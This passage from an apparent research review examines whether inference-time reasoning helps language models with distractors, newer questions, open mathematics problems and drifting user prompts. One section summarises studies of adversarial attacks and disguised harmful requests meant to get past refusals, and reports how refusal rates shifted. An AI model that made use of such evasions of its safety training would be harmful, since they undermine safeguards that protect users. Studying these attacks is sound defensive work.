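The damage varied greatly between models and tasks. The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 80%, is for an 8-billion-parameter model and uses the harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the lowest scores. That model lost 45% by the ordinary average.

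Most of the scores are pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is correct, with k set to eight where a benchmark did not define its own. Sampling k answers and selecting perfectly among them would therefore not have eliminated the drop in scores.

Lee and colleagues also sorted five answers per question from shortest to longest. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on MuSiQue and on customer-service tasks for a shop, but less accurate on logic puzzles and on questions about social bias. With hard distractors, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model in the comparison. Answer length was again uncontrolled, so the result doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors. Treating the distractor as relevant may make an answer both longer and more likely to be wrong.

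Other measurements fit that explanation. The more a distractor resembled the question, the more tokens the models wrote and the less accurate they became. Longer distractors did not produce longer reasoning. If the explanation is right, removing misleading text from the prompt should help more than cutting the reasoning short.

The study also compared ways to make models more resistant to distractors. One prompt told the model to find the relevant material first. The training methods used questions with distractors, and one version of reinforcement learning also rewarded the model for quoting the useful information. The table gives the harmonic mean over all 11 datasets with hard distractors.

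| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 41.6 |
| Prompt | 25.0 | 42.2 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 16.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the answer | 31.5 | 42.3 |
| – and for quoting useful information | 33.4 | 44.4 |

GEPA and two methods that accumulate written advice brought little improvement either. These results don't support a general preference for either frozen weights or training, since fine-tuning on example answers did much worse than leaving the model unchanged, while reinforcement learning did better than any prompt. Reinforcement learning had an advantage, though, because Lee and colleagues used the same procedure to generate the hard distractors for training and most of those for testing.

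### Attacks as the extreme case

Barker and colleagues call their altered questions attacks, but they chose the new numbers without looking for ones that would make a model fail. A real attacker does look. If A(x) is the set of changes an attacker may make to input x, ordinary accuracy under shift is an average over new inputs, while accuracy under attack is

E[ min over x′ in A(x) of correct(x′) ],

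where correct(x′) is 1 if the model handles x′ properly and 0 if it does not. A single failure anywhere in A(x) is enough. If a model fails on 2% of variants at random, an attacker who can try 50 of them succeeds about 64% of the time. An inference-time method can therefore raise average accuracy and still give little protection.

Gema and colleagues cite early evidence from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), in which Zaremba and colleagues found that reasoning models became more robust to attacks when they used more computation to reason. Zaremba and colleagues also found cases in which a model got stuck in unproductive loops of reasoning.

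Distracting text, which was harmful elsewhere, had mixed effects on resistance to attack. Lee and colleagues gave four models disguised harmful requests, with and without random text around them. Adding a random document to the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate from 38% to 49% but lowered GPT-OSS 120B's from 82% to 76%. The models did not refuse noticeably more harmless requests. Lee and colleagues suggest that the irrelevant text makes the disguise stand out, but they did not test this.

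*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning made smaller open models more robust when the reasoning was hidden from attackers, but less robust when attackers had access to the intermediate steps. Harmful content is more likely to appear somewhere in a longer chain before the final answer. If the model uses tools, hiding the chain removes only part of this risk, because the intermediate steps can themselves have effects.

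*Get RICH or Die Scaling*, an ICLR 2026 paper, argues that extra computation helps when a model can recognise the parts that make up an unfamiliar input. The model can then apply its safety instructions to that input, and more reasoning helps it combine the parts and follow the instructions. If an attack has made the parts unrecognisable, the model has nothing reliable to reason about.

The paper tested this on models that take both images and text, where an attacker can alter the image. In its original form, one model gained little robustness from extra reasoning, but it gained significantly more after the researchers replaced its image-processing component with one trained to withstand such alterations. The argument is close to the sceptical view of frozen models, since the benefit of extra reasoning depended on what earlier training had made familiar.

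## Questions newer than the training data, open problems and real user prompts

Edited questions stay close to published originals, and models trained from scratch on artificial tasks are far simpler than the ones people use. Researchers therefore have to test leading models directly to learn how they handle unfamiliar questions, but the developers do not disclose the training data. In most studies, researchers instead infer from a test's subject or date that it is out of distribution. For example, they treat a competition as new if it took place after the model's training cut-off, the date of its newest training data.

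This inference fails if the training data contain the test questions or information that gives away their answers. Such contamination can shrink or inflate the measured gain from an inference-time method. If every sample contains a memorized answer, voting adds nothing. If only one sample in ten contains it, 16 samples will include it 81% of the time, and a good verifier can then select it, producing a gain that looks like reasoning but comes from memorization.

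Researchers have three partial remedies: questions written after a model's training ended, unsolved problems, and logs of real users' prompts. New questions soon predate the training cutoffs of newer models, solutions to open problems are hard to check, and logs seldom include correct answers.

### Problems sorted by date

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects problems from programming contest sites and records when each one appeared, so researchers can score a model only on problems published after its training cut-off. In the original study, a DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of the problems that one site published in May 2023 and almost none of those from September. The score of Codestral, another coding model, fell less sharply, from 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones.

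The method needs a steady supply of new problems. Version 6 of the benchmark has 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025. If a model's training data run past that date, none of these problems is newer than the data. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, still used this version. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis from the same month, acknowledges that the models it used came out after the benchmark's last problems, so contamination may have affected their scores.

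*MathArena* (2025) does the same for mathematics, using problems from new human competitions. It tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven 2025 competitions and found further evidence of contamination in older benchmarks. Those problems are a clean test only for models trained before the competitions.

Benchmark owners can also keep some problems secret. Epoch AI, a research group, tested GPT-5.2 Pro, which has since been superseded, on the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved five of those 28 (18%) and ten of the 20 that Epoch had withheld (50%). Contamination would have produced the opposite pattern, but the two sets are small and may differ in difficulty, so the result does not rule out a small contamination effect.

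### What a fall after the cut-off can mean

A model can do worse on newer questions even if it has memorised nothing. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, asked five leading models to forecast events that took place after the models' training cut-offs. Relative to a human crowd's forecasts, four of the five did better on earlier events than on later ones, which the usual check would count as contamination. This is probably because a model's knowledge of the world becomes less useful as time passes.

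Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate this effect from memorisation. They score forecasts by squared error, which ranges from 0 to 1. If a model's average error on events before its cut-off is 0.15, its error without memorised information could be anything from 0.15 to 1. Collecting more questions does not narrow this range.

Even a partial memory of an outcome can inflate a model's forecasting score considerably. Suppose that, without any such memory, a model would give a 40% probability to an event that did happen, for a squared error of 0.36. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, cuts the error by three quarters, to 0.09.

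One solution is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cut-off, because error should change only gradually if the model hasn't memorised the outcomes. Another is to subtract the change seen in a second model that cannot have memorised any of them. This assumes that, without memorisation, both models' performance would change over time in the same way. Using such methods, Zhang and Stadie found a jump at the cut-off in one case, but no significant leakage at the cut-offs they tested in five models that had looked contaminated.

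Programming puzzles do not go out of date as news does, but their difficulty can vary from month to month, so a moderate fall like Codestral's may only reflect harder puzzles. Gradual change is less likely to explain the DeepSeek model's fall from 60% to almost nothing in four months.

### Gains before and after the cut-off

The LiveCodeBench figures compare accuracy on old and new problems, but to find out whether an inference-time method holds up, researchers need to compare its gain on each. Even that comparison can mislead. Suppose voting raises accuracy from 80% to 84% on old problems and from 50% to 60% on new ones. The gain is larger on the new problems, but voting removed a fifth of the errors in both cases. Contamination may have left fewer errors to correct on the old problems.

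AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 allow a rough comparison of older and newer questions. The written lessons of Cai and colleagues raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 2.7 points on AIME 2024, from 80.0%, and by 5.4 points on AIME 2025, from 67.9%. That removed about 14% of the errors on the older contest and 17% on the newer one, so the benefit did not shrink. However, each contest has only 30 problems, and it is unclear whether the model's training data included either one.

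Researchers often run a model many times on each problem to reduce noise, but this removes only part of it. Let p_j be the model's chance of solving problem j. With J problems and n runs of each, the variance of the average score is

Var(p_j) / J + mean[p_j(1 − p_j)] / (J · n).

The first term reflects which problems happened to be in the contest, and the second reflects chance in the model's sampling. More runs shrink only the second term. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, the second term is zero, and the standard error is 9.1 points regardless of the number of runs. Treating 32 runs of 30 problems as 960 separate questions would give a standard error of only 1.6 points.

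Comparing two methods on the same problems reduces the noise, and the noise that remains depends on how much the gain varies between problems. If the gain's standard deviation is 20 points, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points with 30 problems and 3 points with MathArena's 162. By that estimate, neither of DeepSeek's gains would be enough to show that the lessons help on competition problems in general.

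### ARC-AGI and the value of keeping earlier reasoning

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks whose tasks are meant to be new to the model. In the first two editions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The table gives scores in percent from the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the series.

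| Model, with 2026 test date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.6, July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |

The best models have now practically solved all three editions of ARC-AGI. Buntz (2026) reported in *Research & Development World* that every leading model tested scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. A high score on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles did not guarantee a high score on ARC-AGI-3's games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

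ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives unusually direct evidence about inference-time adaptation because it tests one model in two set-ups. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The table gives percentage scores at each level of reasoning effort.

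| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Preserving the reasoning added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. With it, the score barely depended on the effort level, whereas with notes alone the score rose steeply from low effort to maximum. The better set-up was also cheaper at every level, presumably because the model did not have to work out the same rules again. OpenAI reports that the same two changes had also improved GPT-5.6's score.

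Training contributed at least as much as context management. GPT-5.6's 7.8% dates from July, before ARC Prize adopted the second set-up, so it should probably be compared with the 62.7% that GPT-6 Astra scored using notes alone. The newer model was about 55 points better even without its developer's context management.

The two set-ups differ in what the model remembers, so they do not measure the value of searching through several candidate moves. A prize competition for the same benchmark provides limited evidence on that question. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes a winning entry that ran a frozen open-weight model inside a program that could generate several actions and have an arbiter choose between them, much like best-of-N. The entry's best run had both features switched off. The entrant also found that results on the public games predicted the leaderboard score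 poorly, so tuning on those games would have been risky.

With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It therefore can't have relied on blind trial and error in the games, although it may have tried out moves in its hidden reasoning.

It is harder to say how far the games are from the training data. A new game can have unfamiliar rules but the same format as public examples, and developers can train on those examples or on imitations of them. ARC Prize itself notes that the games have a narrow format, predictable mechanics and fixed goals.

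### Open problems in mathematics

An open problem has no published solution that a model could have memorized. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

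*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Complete computer-checkable proofs accompany 42%. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases, while most prove or disprove a general statement.

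These results refute the strongest version of the sceptical view, that a frozen model can only reproduce solutions from its training data. They do not conflict with the information theorem, which has little relevance to mathematics.

A weaker version, that the model combines methods it learned in training, is harder to reject. One of the papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a strip where nobody had been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues note that the paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects the "clever new ideas" in the papers to be useful for other problems once mathematicians understand them. Both assessments may be right, since human mathematicians also make discoveries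 by combining known methods.

The release gives much less evidence about how much inference-time methods contributed. To measure a gain, OpenAI would have had to run the same model on the same 4,000 problems with little or no reasoning, or give an older model the same three hours. A single prompt rules out a long series of graded attempts or user corrections, so the results must have come mostly from the model's own reasoning. But the model learned to reason at such length during training, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

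The success rate also depends on the choice of problems. The model fully solved about 6% of the 4,000 problems and made at least partial progress on about 9%. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. When OpenAI published ten results in August, it did not say how many problems it had tried without success (Willison, 2026), so outsiders could not calculate a rate.

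Two of the October results, including the one on the zeta function, did not follow the standard procedure. OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten results. Constantin reports that an independent group of mathematicians advising OpenAI had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. If companies also published this information for failed attempts, outsiders could begin to estimate how success depends on computation.

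### Drift in real user prompts

Most people use models for ordinary requests, which change as users and their habits change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* studies these changes in WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access. The researchers grouped the requests by date, region and type of user (how early they joined and how often they wrote), which gave 192 pairs of source and target data.

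For each pair, they fine-tuned one model on source requests and another on target requests, using the OpenAI models' replies as example answers. Both then answered the same 100 target requests, and GPT-4o judged which reply was better. The table gives averages over three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. MAUVE, the similarity score, is about 0.96 for two random samples of the requests.

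| Source and target differ in | MAUVE | Source-trained model loses | Source-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The abstract summarises these results as a "73% average loss" in performance. That figure is the share of comparisons the source-trained model lost, not a drop in accuracy, and a model can lose most comparisons by small margins.

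The size of the shift does not explain the results well. Measured by MAUVE, requests from different types of user were slightly more alike than requests from different dates, yet the loss rate was twice as high across user types. The study design may explain some of this. In the date comparisons, the target-trained model was trained on all requests up to the test month, including the earlier months that supplied the source data, so its training was similar to the source-trained model's. In the user comparisons, the two models were trained on data from separate groups of users.

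Repetition may also have helped the target-trained models. Frequent users often sent the same template with small changes, so a model trained on their requests could have seen near-copies of the test requests. Some regional differences were in language, since one of the Paris examples was in French although the researchers had tried to keep only English requests.

In the comparisons by date, the source-trained model tended to lose more often as the gap between training and testing grew. Later requests were often longer and contained more explicit instructions about format. A prompt or list of lessons written for early users could become outdated in the same way, although it would be easier to replace than a fine-tuned model.

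Every model in these comparisons was fine-tuned, so the results do not show how well a frozen model would have performed. Testing that would require running the original model on the target requests, with either a plain prompt or a few examples from the source group. If the original model beat the source-trained one, narrow fine-tuning would be the problem. If it did no better, the target requests would probably require something that only target data can supply, though recent examples in the prompt might be enough.
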